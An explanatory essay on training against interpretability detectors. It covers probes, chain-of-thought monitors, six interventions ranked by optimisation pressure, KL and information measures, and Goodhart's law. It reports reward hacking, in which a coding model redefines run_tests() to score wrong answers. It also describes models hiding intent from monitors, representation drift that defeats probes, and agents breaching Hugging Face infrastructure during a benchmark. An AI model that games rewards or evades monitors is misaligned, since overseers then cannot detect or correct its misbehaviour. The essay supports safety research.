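# How strongly model developers optimise against interpretability signals: from gradients through a detector to repairing the environment

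## Detectors, training signals and the worry about combining them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its tools, the detector, takes a measurement from a model's internals (an interpretability signal) and turns it into a score or a flag for an unwanted property, such as deception or cheating on a task. Developers can use a detector to inspect a trained model, or they can let its score influence training in the hope of removing the property. Researchers disagree sharply about training on a detector, because it can lower the score either by stopping the bad behaviour or by changing it into a form that the detector misses.

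The likelihood of the bad outcome seems to depend on how developers use the score. Some methods use it to update the model's weights at every training step, while others only prompt a person to fix a faulty exercise. The methods differ in optimisation pressure, the degree to which development favours models or outputs because a detector scores them well.

### What a detector reads

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then rewrites that list, and the last layer produces a prediction for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. A large model has thousands of them per token at every layer, and a single one rarely has an obvious meaning.

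A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. They collect texts that contain a concept and texts that do not, run the model over both, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit weights that separate the two groups. For a linear probe the result is a vector w, as long as the activation vector h, and a constant b:

score = w·h + b

The dot product multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results, so the score measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. A logistic function can convert the score into a probability, and the probe flags the response if that probability is above a threshold. For example, suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and a probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −1. A dishonest response with h = (3, 0) scores 2, or a probability of about 0.88. An honest one with h = (0, 0) scores −1, or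 about 0.27. The threshold determines both the recall (the share of bad cases the probe flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of good cases it flags by mistake), and lowering it raises both.

This procedure does not guarantee that w is the direction along which the model encodes the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a probe may learn a different direction if that direction separates the examples more accurately. (They work at Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability-based training.) A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation on examples without the concept from the average activation on examples with it.

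Another way to read activations is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients f at zero for any given input. Each direction with its coefficient is a feature. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labelled examples to train, and people name its features afterwards by looking at the texts that produce large coefficients. These names can be misleading. *The Story So Far* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and that attempts to detect lies with such features generally did no better than simpler methods. For training purposes, though, a feature coefficient is much the same as a probe score, since both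 are numbers computed from h.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something else to monitor. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that checks this reasoning for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) showed that such monitoring works on reasoning models like OpenAI's o3-mini in coding tasks, and can catch far more misbehaviour than a monitor that sees only actions and outputs.

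Like a probe, a chain-of-thought monitor scores an intermediate stage of the model's work, and a developer could train on that score. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) points out that if training makes a probe unreliable, researchers can fit new ones at other layers or on other data, but once reasoning has moved out of the text and into the activations, no chain-of-thought monitor will find it. Human auditors also lose more when training makes the text unreliable, because they can read a chain of thought directly but not a vector of activations.

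### The inner and the outer loop

Model development runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, which is automatic, the training program takes a batch of data, measures how far the model's outputs fall short of the objective, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each weight to improve) and applies a small update. It repeats this many times, and nobody looks at the individual steps. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces its own data. It samples complete responses or action sequences, called rollouts. A reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely.

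People run the outer loop. They choose the data and build the environments, meaning the tasks and the programs that score them. They start runs with different settings, save checkpoints (copies of the weights at particular moments), evaluate them, discard some, and change something before the next run. This loop is far slower than the inner one, and each iteration depends on human judgement, but it is still a form of optimisation. A team that keeps retraining until its detector stops flagging problems is using the detector to select models, even if the detector's score never enters a loss function.

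### A coding environment with a flaw

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built an environment from medium and hard programming problems on the practice site LeetCode and used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. A response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and a further 3.0 if it passes every unit test. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The flaw is that if the response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the environment's. The model can then collect the full 3.5 for a wrong answer by writing a version that returns at once or one that prints the test cases without checking them.

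Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the designers intended. The incentive is large because the model initially solves only about 20 per cent of the problems, so an honest attempt that compiles earns about 1.1 on average (0.5 plus a fifth of 3.0), while a hack that works earns 3.5. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat, but it learned to do so in all ten runs that Wong and colleagues did without countermeasures.

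A developer could then add a probe that fires when the model overwrites the tests. A linear probe, w·h + b, is enough to follow the argument, but Wong and colleagues used a more complex one, with an attention mechanism that weighs the tokens of a response against one another and a small neural network on top. They trained their main version on examples from outside the coding environment and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the good cases in a validation set.

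This hack is unusually easy to detect, because a developer could search the response for a definition of run_tests(). That makes the example convenient for research, since the search supplies true labels to compare with the probe's outputs. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* (2026) describes an experiment on similarly checkable hacks. Those that emerged were often low-effort and obvious, and hidden ones, where a probe would have been most useful, almost never appeared.

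When the probe flags a rollout, the developer has at least six options. From the strongest optimisation pressure to the weakest, they are:

1. **Gradients through the detector.** The developer adds the probe's score to the training loss and differentiates through it, so that every update moves the weights directly towards activations that score lower.
2. **Reward shaping.** The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of each flagged rollout, and the policy learns from the reduced reward without any gradient passing through the probe.
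3. **Rejection sampling.** The developer drops flagged rollouts from the batch (in reinforcement learning, screening) and updates the policy on the rest.
4. **Checkpoint selection.** The developer trains without the probe, runs it on several checkpoints or several finished runs, and keeps the one with the fewest flags.
5. **Data filtering.** The developer uses the flags to find the training examples that teach the behaviour, removes them, and trains on what remains.
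6. **Repair.** The developer treats the flag as a bug report, reads the rollout, and changes the environment so that a redefined run_tests() no longer earns anything.

Most of these appear in two essays from 2026. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes gradients from rewards and says that differentiating through a probe gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives a longer list of responses to detected misbehaviour, including penalties, discards, offline filtering and environment fixes. The order above rests on an intuitive hypothesis that experiments can contradict: the more often and the more precisely the detector's score reaches the weights, the more likely training is to find the detector's blind spots.

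### The worry, in 2022 and in 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the worry in item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect attempts to align advanced AI to fail. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours partly more aligned thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

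Suppose a batch from the coding environment contains 100 hacks and the probe, with a recall of 90 per cent, flags 90 of them. If the developer penalises those 90, the other ten are the only hacks that still earn full reward. If those ten have something in common, such as a comment that explains the fake tests as a helpful addition, the next update makes commented hacks more common. After some rounds, the probe catches far fewer than 90 per cent of the current hacks, although nobody has altered it. The same updates also strengthen any honest solutions in the batch, and we can't tell from this argument which effect is larger.

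In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stated the worry as a rule against what he called "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, discusses it alongside Yudkowsky's statement. Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can analyse M with a technique T. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X, never on M or T. He reasons that the developer relies on T to find out that the model is misbehaving, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it, so the developer loses the ability to detect misbehaviour where it matters most. The rule is broader than Yudkowsky's remark because it covers a chain of thought as well as a probe.

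Byrnes accepts the argument for straightforward training of language models and traces it to a closed loop. The detector's score changes the loss or the reward, which changes the weights, which produce the activations that the detector reads next. Training can favour any weight change that lowers the score, including changes that leave the behaviour as it was. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025) compares a slower version of the loop, which involves developers, to natural selection: developers remove the bad behaviours they catch, further training for capabilities produces new ones, they catch some of those, and over many generations the population shifts towards behaviours that interpretability tools miss.

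The best-known early evidence concerned chains of thought rather than probes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising models' "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. That result supports the worry, though the set-up made it more likely. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the experimenters hid the model's actions from the monitor to study pressure on the reasoning alone. A commenter, Josh Levy, objected that the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty was therefore to clean up its reasoning while still carrying out the hack in its code.

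After developers train a model against a detector, a low score from that detector is only weak evidence that the model is honest, because an evasive model would also score low. This explains the interest in held-out detectors, which developers keep out of training and selection so that their scores stay informative. Nanda and others disagree with Mowshowitz about whether the worry justifies a ban or only this kind of precaution.

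### Two ways to get past a probe

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can learn to evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the policy shifts towards unwanted outputs that the probe already missed before training. The commented hacks above are an example. In representation evasion, the policy changes its internal representations so that the probe gives the same output a lower score.

To tell them apart, researchers take a text that the trained model wrote and run both the trained model and the original base model over it. The base model's activations have not moved, so a low score there means that the text itself gets past the probe. The difference between the two scores on the same text is the representation drift:

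drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the base model's activations

If a hack scores 0.9 on the base model and 0.3 on the trained one, the drift is −0.6, and the representations have changed. If it scores 0.3 on both, the drift is zero and the evasion is purely semantic. The invented two-number model shows how representation evasion can work. Its probe had w = (1, 0), and a dishonest response gave h = (3, 0). If training moves that response to h = (0, 3), the score falls from 2 to −1, the same score an honest response gets. The information is still there in the second number, but the probe gives that number no weight. A new probe with w = (0, 1) would detect it. Fel and colleagues observed a similar shift in an image model, where the direction that encoded a picture's background moved away from the direction they were penalising.

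Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues use parallel terms in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). An "obfuscated policy" writes deceptive text that evades the detector, typically by including a justification for the hack, while "obfuscated activations" are internal representations that no longer trigger it. They also found that representations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a detector penalty. Drift that makes the detector less effective therefore does not prove that the penalty caused it, and experiments need a comparison run without the penalty. The word "evasion" also does not imply that the model has a plan, since gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" for this reason.

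Representation evasion worries people more than semantic evasion because it can leave the output unchanged. A policy that has learned semantic evasion still produces a visible hack, which a person or a second model can find. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes the evasive texts that Taufeeque and colleagues collected as fairly easy to spot by reading. Wong and colleagues add that representation evasion may also break other interpretability tools in ways that do not show in the responses. In the coding environment, a developer could still read the code, but when a lie leaves no trace in the text, the activations may be the only evidence.

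## What optimisation pressure is and how it can be measured

The ranking of the six interventions assumes that some put more optimisation pressure on a detector than others, but "pressure" covers several things. Developers can differentiate through a probe or use the same probe to choose between two finished models. These uses differ in how much information developers get from each reading, how many readings they take, how finely they can adjust the model in response, and what they do with the flagged cases. We can measure some of these differences, but no single number reproduces the whole ranking.

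### Four quantities in one word

Information per use is the information that the training process gets from one reading of the detector. A thresholded flag gives at most one bit, a score gives a number, and a gradient gives a vector with an entry for every activation. For the linear probe, score = w·h + b, the gradient with respect to the activations h is w, so one reading reveals the whole direction that the probe measures. Working out w from activations and their scores alone would take about as many scored examples as w has entries.

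Frequency is the number of readings in a run. Whether the developer refits the probe during the run also matters. Nanda argues in the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that refitting a probe and continuing to train puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". A model can defeat a frozen probe by moving the concept to another direction, but this soon stops working if the developer refits the probe every hundred steps. The score then stays low only if the model behaves well or its representations become hard for any probe to read.

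Fineness of search is how small a change the process can make in response to the detector. Gradient descent through a probe can adjust every weight slightly. Reinforcement learning without that gradient can only favour some sampled rollouts over others, so it depends on the policy happening to produce a response that scores a little lower. Checkpoint selection can only accept or reject whole models. Nanda writes that he doesn't know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it, so a coarser search may not be much safer. One commenter on his essay expected reinforcement learning to be worse, because what the model learned would generalise to more probes, while backpropagation through a specific probe would probably defeat only that probe.

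The remaining quantity is how the update treats flagged cases, since it can push the model away from them or merely omit them. Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and strengthens those with above-average reward for the group. Suppose a group contains two honest failures, which earn 0.5 each, and two hacks, which earn 3.5 each, and the probe flags only one of the hacks. The table shows each response's reward minus the group average, which determines how strongly the update favours that response. It omits a further step that rescales these values.

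| Response | No intervention | Penalty of 3.0 on the flagged hack | Flagged hack dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest failure | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| Flagged hack | −1.5 + 3.0 = +1.5 | −0.75 | no effect |
| Unflagged hack | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2.0 |

Both interventions strengthen the hack that the probe missed. The penalty also weakens the flagged hack, so the update contains a direct contrast between a hack that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Dropping the flagged hack removes that contrast, because the update is no longer computed from the flagged text. The flagged hack can still become less likely, since the probabilities of all responses add up to one and strengthening some responses weakens the rest.

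The six interventions differ on all four quantities:

| Intervention | One reading passes on | Readings | Finest possible adjustment | Flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the detector | A vector | Every rollout, possibly every token | Any small change to the weights | Pushes away |
| Reward shaping | A number or one bit | Every rollout | Preference among sampled rollouts | Pushes away |
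| Rejection sampling | One bit | Every rollout | Preference among sampled rollouts | Omits |
| Checkpoint selection | A share of one choice | Once per checkpoint | Choice among whole models | Omits |
| Data filtering | One bit | Once per training example | Choice among existing examples | Omits |
| Repair | Whatever the developer learns by reading | A few times | A change that the developer designs | Removes the incentive |

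### How far selection moves a policy

The usual measure of how much a policy has changed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original policy π gives a response y the probability π(y), and the new policy q gives it q(y), then

D(q ‖ π) = average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over responses y drawn from q

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If every response the new policy produces is twice as likely as before, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

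Rejection sampling is the simplest case. Suppose a developer keeps only unflagged samples, and a share p of the samples passes. Every surviving response becomes 1/p times as likely and every flagged one gets probability zero. The ratio q(y)/π(y) is therefore 1/p for everything that remains, and

D = ln(1/p)

Discarding the 5 per cent of samples that a probe flags moves the distribution by ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. This distance depends as much on the policy as on the probe. If 90 per cent of the rollouts are hacks, and the probe has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, only 18.5 per cent of the batch survives. The distribution then moves 1.69 nats, more than thirty times as far, with the same probe and threshold. These are distances to the filtered distribution, and a single gradient step on the surviving samples covers only part of them. Filtering again with the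 same probe would change nothing, since every remaining sample passes, but in reinforcement learning there is usually more to remove because the task reward keeps making hacks more common.

Best-of-n sampling is a close relative of rejection sampling. The developer draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the best. If no two responses tie, the chosen response's rank in the original distribution, written as a number u between 0 and 1, has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

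D = ln n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is only about 5.9. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each possible response is so unlikely that the n samples rarely repeat. It can be far too high when there are few possible responses, as in the paper's example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best of n samples is then good with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit.

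The same reasoning applies to a detector that returns only pass or fail. If a share p of responses passes, choosing a passing one from a sample of any size can move the distribution by at most ln(1/p), which is 0.05 nats at a pass rate of 95 per cent. At that rate, drawing a thousand samples adds almost nothing to drawing ten. A detector that returns a continuous score has no such ceiling, because there is always a passing response that scores lower still. This is a reason to threshold a probe's output before selecting on it, although a threshold does not make the probe's errors less exploitable.

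In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimisation process by the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. A process that lands in the best 1/1,024 of outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. By this measure, passing a filter with acceptance rate p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is the KL divergence of rejection sampling expressed in bits.

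Any such measure needs a baseline. The proposals reviewed in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compare outcomes with a default distribution, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. For studying a detector's effect on a training run, the same run without the detector is a fairer default than the base model. Comparing with the base model attributes too much to the detector, because the task reward alone may account for most of the distance between the base model and the trained one. The fairer comparison is harder to make, since it requires a second run, and two runs with different random seeds also differ for reasons unrelated to the detector.

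### Counting the bits that a detector passes on

KL divergence describes the result of optimisation. We can also count what goes in, meaning the information that reaches the training process from the detector. A flag carries a full bit only if flagged and unflagged outcomes are equally likely. If the flag rate is f, each flag carries on average at most

H(f) = −f·log₂ f − (1−f)·log₂(1−f)

bits. At a flag rate of 5 per cent this is 0.286 bits, because most of the time the answer is the expected "not flagged".

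Wong and colleagues trained the coding model for 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step (16 prompts with 16 responses each), or 102,400 rollouts in total. At a 5 per cent flag rate, one flag per rollout carries at most 0.286 bits, so the detector passes on at most about 29,000 bits during training. Choosing one of k checkpoints or finished runs passes on at most log₂ k bits, which is three bits for eight checkpoints and about ten for a thousand runs. Selection using ten bits has little chance of finding an intricate way around a probe unless training already produces one fairly often. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar point by comparing a test used to find people who speak French with a cash prize for passing it, which anyone can win by looking up the phrase.

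Gradients are at the other extreme. A vector with 2,000 entries of 16 bits each can hold 32,000 bits, so the gradient at a single token could hold more information than all the run's flags combined. The actual information content can be much smaller than this capacity. For example, a linear probe returns the same gradient w every time, so a second reading adds no information.

The bit counts support separating checkpoint selection from the interventions that act on every rollout, but they can't rank the rest of the list. A thresholded penalty and screening receive the same flags on the same rollouts, so both receive 29,000 bits, but the penalty pushes the model away from flagged cases, while screening leaves them out of training. Their effects also differed in Wong and colleagues' runs, where there was no representation drift under screening. The bit count also doesn't reflect the size of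 a penalty, so Wong and colleagues use a separate measure, monitor reward dominance, to compare the penalty with the rest of the reward.

Data filtering is a more awkward case because it is near the bottom of the ranking but can take more bits from the probe than reinforcement learning does. If a developer runs a probe over a million training examples and removes the 5 per cent that it flags, this takes about 286,000 bits, ten times as many as the reinforcement learning run. But the filter goes over existing examples only once. During reinforcement learning, the flags from the first 199 steps shape the policy that produces the rollouts at step 200, so a small advantage for texts that the probe misses can build up. A useful measure of frequency would count only the readings that feed back in this way.

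A small number of bits can still have a large effect. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) showed that, in a toy world made of a tape of bits, a single observed bit can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimisation, in Yudkowsky's sense. The same can happen with a detector. If a policy can already write both bare and commented hacks, a few flags are enough to move it from one style to the other, and the flags don't have to contain the text of the comments. A more capable model has more such alternatives, so the same number of bits may do more damage in a larger model.

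### Reward models as a precedent

The question of how far one can optimise against a learned score arose in reinforcement learning from human feedback before interpretability researchers asked it. This method uses a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers noticed early on that pushing the reward model's score too high makes responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

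"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a model in place of human judges because human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale needed. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, defined what counted as a good response. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which neither method used.

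In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The coefficient α gives the early gains and β the later losses. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain is gone. The best-of-n curve also passed a proper test: Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with n up to 1,000 and then found that it held for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

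Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline in the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same and the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, although the researchers tried only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had about the same effect as stopping earlier, but the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

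Gao and colleagues warn against using these curves as a common scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and the same amount of over-optimisation. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward, because a policy can change its phrasing, and so increase KL, without affecting the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change, on the other hand, can alter behaviour a great deal while adding almost no KL. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold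 score. A KL budget is therefore useful for deciding when to stop a particular method, but it is a poor basis for saying that screening exerts less pressure than a penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Its gold score was the share of comparisons that a response wins according to GPT-4. The reinforcement learning curve fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A developer can thus over-optimise a preference signal even without an explicit scorer in the training loop.

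Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their model treats the true quality of each response as a random draw with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K) in quality. The data set a second limit: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't point to anything better than the best of those. If every compared response is relevant to the prompt, the two limits together are

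gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, the data do not support further optimisation against the proxy. Because of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises this limit by only about 37 per cent.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 on noiseless labels. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the R² values suggest. The result held for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. The experiments did not include training a policy. If the result carries over to detectors, ten times as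 many labelled examples would let a developer optimise against a probe only about 2.3 nats further.

The proxy reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were separate networks with fixed weights that read only the policy's text. The policy could find texts that the proxy overrated, which corresponds to semantic evasion, but it could not change how the proxy processed them. A probe reads the policy's own activations, which training can change, so it can also fail through representation evasion. The reward-model curves therefore describe only one of the two ways training can defeat a probe, and accuracy may fall sooner when both are possible.

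Gao and colleagues also calculated the expected effect of regularly retraining the proxy. If α and β stay constant and d adds up across rounds, splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by β·d·ln k. This supports Nanda's guess that refreshing a probe would make training on it more effective. Nanda also worries that later probes may become impossible to train. The calculation does not address this problem, which does not arise for a reward model that reads only text.

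### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these results is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only see a metric M, and keeps the cases where M is above a threshold. Here the regulator is the developer, G is honest behaviour, and M is how clean the detector rates a response.

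Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. If G and the error are normally distributed, the expected gain in G is a fixed fraction of the gain in M, Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Any intervention that selects on an imperfect detector has this problem, including a choice among a few checkpoints. The problem is fairly harmless on its own, because responses that look cleaner to the detector are still better on average.

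That reassurance depends on the distribution of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same additive model and finds that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, in which optimisation becomes useless at worst. If large errors are much more common, with the error following a power law that has a thicker tail than the goal, then M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, and selecting harder tends to lower G. A probe that is slightly wrong about most texts and wildly wrong about a rare kind resembles this case, and its average accuracy on a validation set would barely reflect the rare kind.

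Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relation between M and G was observed. The metric may have been a simplification that worked only in the familiar range, or the relation itself may change outside it. Gao and colleagues think this mechanism explains most of the decline in their gold scores, since simple noise can't make the true score fall. In their example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Detectors can fail in the same way. The coding hacks differed from the training data of Wong and colleagues' main probe even before the policy's training began to change them. Semantic evasion can start as a regressional effect, when a few hacks happen to get past the probe, and become an extremal one as training moves the policy towards kinds of text absent from the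 probe's training data.

Both of these mechanisms need only selection, whereas causal Goodhart needs an intervention, an action that changes how the metric comes about. In the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric M directly and leaves everything else as it was, like a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anything. Representation evasion has the same structure, with activations in place of grades. Gradients through the detector encourage it most directly, because they indicate which changes would move the metric. Reward shaping and screening select among rollouts, but they also update the weights, so over a long run they could have the same result. Choosing among finished checkpoints changes no weights, but it can still favour a model whose representations happened to drift out of the probe's range. Taufeeque and colleagues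 found that such drift occurs even when training uses no detector.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent that has its own goals and acts on its knowledge of what the regulator will select for. In a familiar story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. For detectors, the second agent would be a model that knows or guesses how developers will test it and arranges its behaviour or its representations to pass. Gao and colleagues excluded this mechanism in 2022 because their models were not capable of it, and cautioned that their curves might no longer hold once models were. Excluding it is less safe now. Wong and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity benchmark.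 The incident is only indirect evidence, because the agents attacked an evaluation rather than an interpretability tool.

If models do become adversarial in this sense, the bit counts are much less useful. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent learns the regulator's metric in advance and prepares the cases accordingly, so the regulator's own selection serves the agent's goal. This works even if the regulator selects only once. Checkpoint selection, with its three bits, would therefore offer little protection against a model that had already prepared for the test, and filtering data that such a model had written would also do little.

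## Gradients through a detector, and editing activations during training

The most direct way to train on a detector is to add its score to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·s(h)

L_task measures how poorly the model performs the task, h is the activation that the detector reads, s(h) is its score for the unwanted property, and λ determines how much a high score costs. The gradient of a linear probe's score is w, so

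∂L/∂h = ∂L_task/∂h + λw

Gradient descent moves against this derivative, so the detector term pushes every activation a small distance along −w. Backpropagation turns this push into changes to the weights that produced h, in every layer below the probe. If the layer directly below the probe computes h = Wx, the detector term changes W by −ηλwxᵀ in one update with step size η, which lowers the score on x by ηλ‖w‖²‖x‖². Layers above the probe get no gradient from the detector term, so only the task loss trains them.

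The detector term contains no measure of behaviour, so any change in h that lowers the score will satisfy it. In the invented two-number model, the score is the first number minus 1, and a dishonest response starts at h = (3, 0). Suppose the later layers add the two numbers and write the hack when the sum is near 3, and suppose the task rewards the hack, so that L_task = ½(h₁ + h₂ − 3)². If e = 3 − h₁ − h₂ is the shortfall, gradient descent changes the two numbers at these rates:

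h₁: e − λ

h₂: e

At first e is zero, so only the detector term acts, and h₁ falls. This creates a shortfall, so the task gradient pushes both numbers up equally. The shortfall settles at λ/2, where h₁ falls as fast as h₂ rises. With λ = 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the activation reaches (0, 2.9) after about 300 updates. The score has fallen from 2 to −1, the same as for an honest response, but the sum that produces the hack has fallen only from 3 to 2.9.

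Because the task still rewarded the hack, the task gradient moved the information into h₂, which the detector term never acted on. If an honest solution had earned as much reward, training could have lowered the detector's score by switching to that solution.

Training with gradients through a detector belongs at the strong end of the order because it doesn't depend on the policy producing a lower-scoring response by chance. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of a detector penalty in reinforcement learning into two parts. The first makes low-scoring rollouts more likely, and is the only part present in reward shaping. The second passes through the probe and lowers the score of the same text, which pushes the model directly towards representation evasion at every token the probe reads.

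### What happened to the probes

Fel and colleagues note that earlier experiments produced models that kept the unwanted behaviour while the detector's score fell. Their experiments show that the behaviour can also disappear while the probe deteriorates.

In one of them, Qwen3.5-9B played an arithmetic game in which it had to reach a target number, with instructions not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of rollouts that opened the file from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. Penalising the probe's score nearly eliminated this behaviour, with or without gradients through the probe. With gradients, however, the original probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on good and bad cases) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, where chance is 0.5, while without them it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe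 reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was represented differently but was still easy to find.

The policy also had an easy way to earn full reward without opening the file. The prompt gave an interval containing the target, and the target was always the lowest number in that interval, so the policy could learn to answer with that number. That may be why it stopped cheating instead of continuing to cheat in a way the probe missed.

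The second experiment trained two language models to avoid harmful answers by differentiating through a probe for harmfulness. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the harmfulness score on a set of dangerous requests fell from 0.70 to 0.16. The original probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful answer above a random safe one, fell from 0.87 to around 0.6 within 50 updates. After 400 updates it was 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87.

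To check that the gradient was responsible, Fel and colleagues took a training method that had largely preserved the probe and added only the loss through the probe. The original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral (to 0.67) and by 0.10 on a Llama model (to 0.74). They ran each setting once, so the sizes are uncertain, but the effect is in the same direction as in the arithmetic game, where they averaged three runs.

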